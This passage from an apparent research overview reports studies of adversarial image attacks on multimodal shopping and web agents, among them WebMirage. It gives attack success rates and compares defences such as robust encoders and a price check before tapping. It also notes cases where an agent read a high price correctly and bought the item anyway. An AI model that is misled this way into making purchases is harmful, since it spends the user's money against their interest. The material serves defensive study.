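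Qian and Kang warn that their success rates are descriptive percentages, not formal statistical estimates, and they call the encoder comparison preliminary. The jump to 41% is large enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the ranking of SigLIP and InternViT may not be reliable.

### From a simulated tap to a real purchase

In the shopping test, each commercial model received only one screenshot and one instruction, and returned the coordinates of a tap. A real agent might then open the product page, reread the price or check the total at checkout, and any of these steps could stop the purchase.

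To build the perturbation, the attacker also relied on having the screenshot the agent would see, or at least on knowing reliably where the product would appear. A merchant would often lack this information, because a product's position on a real site changes with the screen size, the search results and competing offers.

Many agents can read both the screenshot and the page's underlying code, where the price appears as text. In a preliminary test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on agents that saw only the screenshot, 52% on agents that also had the code, and 13% on agents that had only the code. The last figure is odd, because altered pixels can't directly affect an agent that never sees them. It may reflect ordinary mistakes by code-only agents, and Qian and Kang caution against reading much into it.

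A separate check before acting protected the open agent better than an encoder trained to resist perturbations. The encoder reduced attack success from 82% to 58%, while a system that verified the price before tapping reduced it to 12%. The check also lowered accuracy on unattacked scenarios from 96% to 88%. It works because the attacker has to do more than mislead the model's view of the product. In some of the successful attacks that the researchers inspected, the agent had read the high price correctly and chosen the item anyway.

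In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) also focus on the distinction between the model and the system around it. They argue that fooling a web agent's model doesn't establish control of the browser. Other software first turns the page into a form the model can use, and afterwards turns the model's answer into a click or another action. An attack that fools the model can still fail at either stage.

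Han and colleagues therefore designed their attack, WebMirage, to cover every step from the page to the browser's action, including changes in how the page appears. They evaluated it with four agent configurations and six multimodal models on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a sandbox. This setting is more realistic than a single tap on a prepared screenshot, but Qian and Kang point out that live platforms may also limit repeated requests or flag unusual behaviour. Their own experiments included no real transactions.
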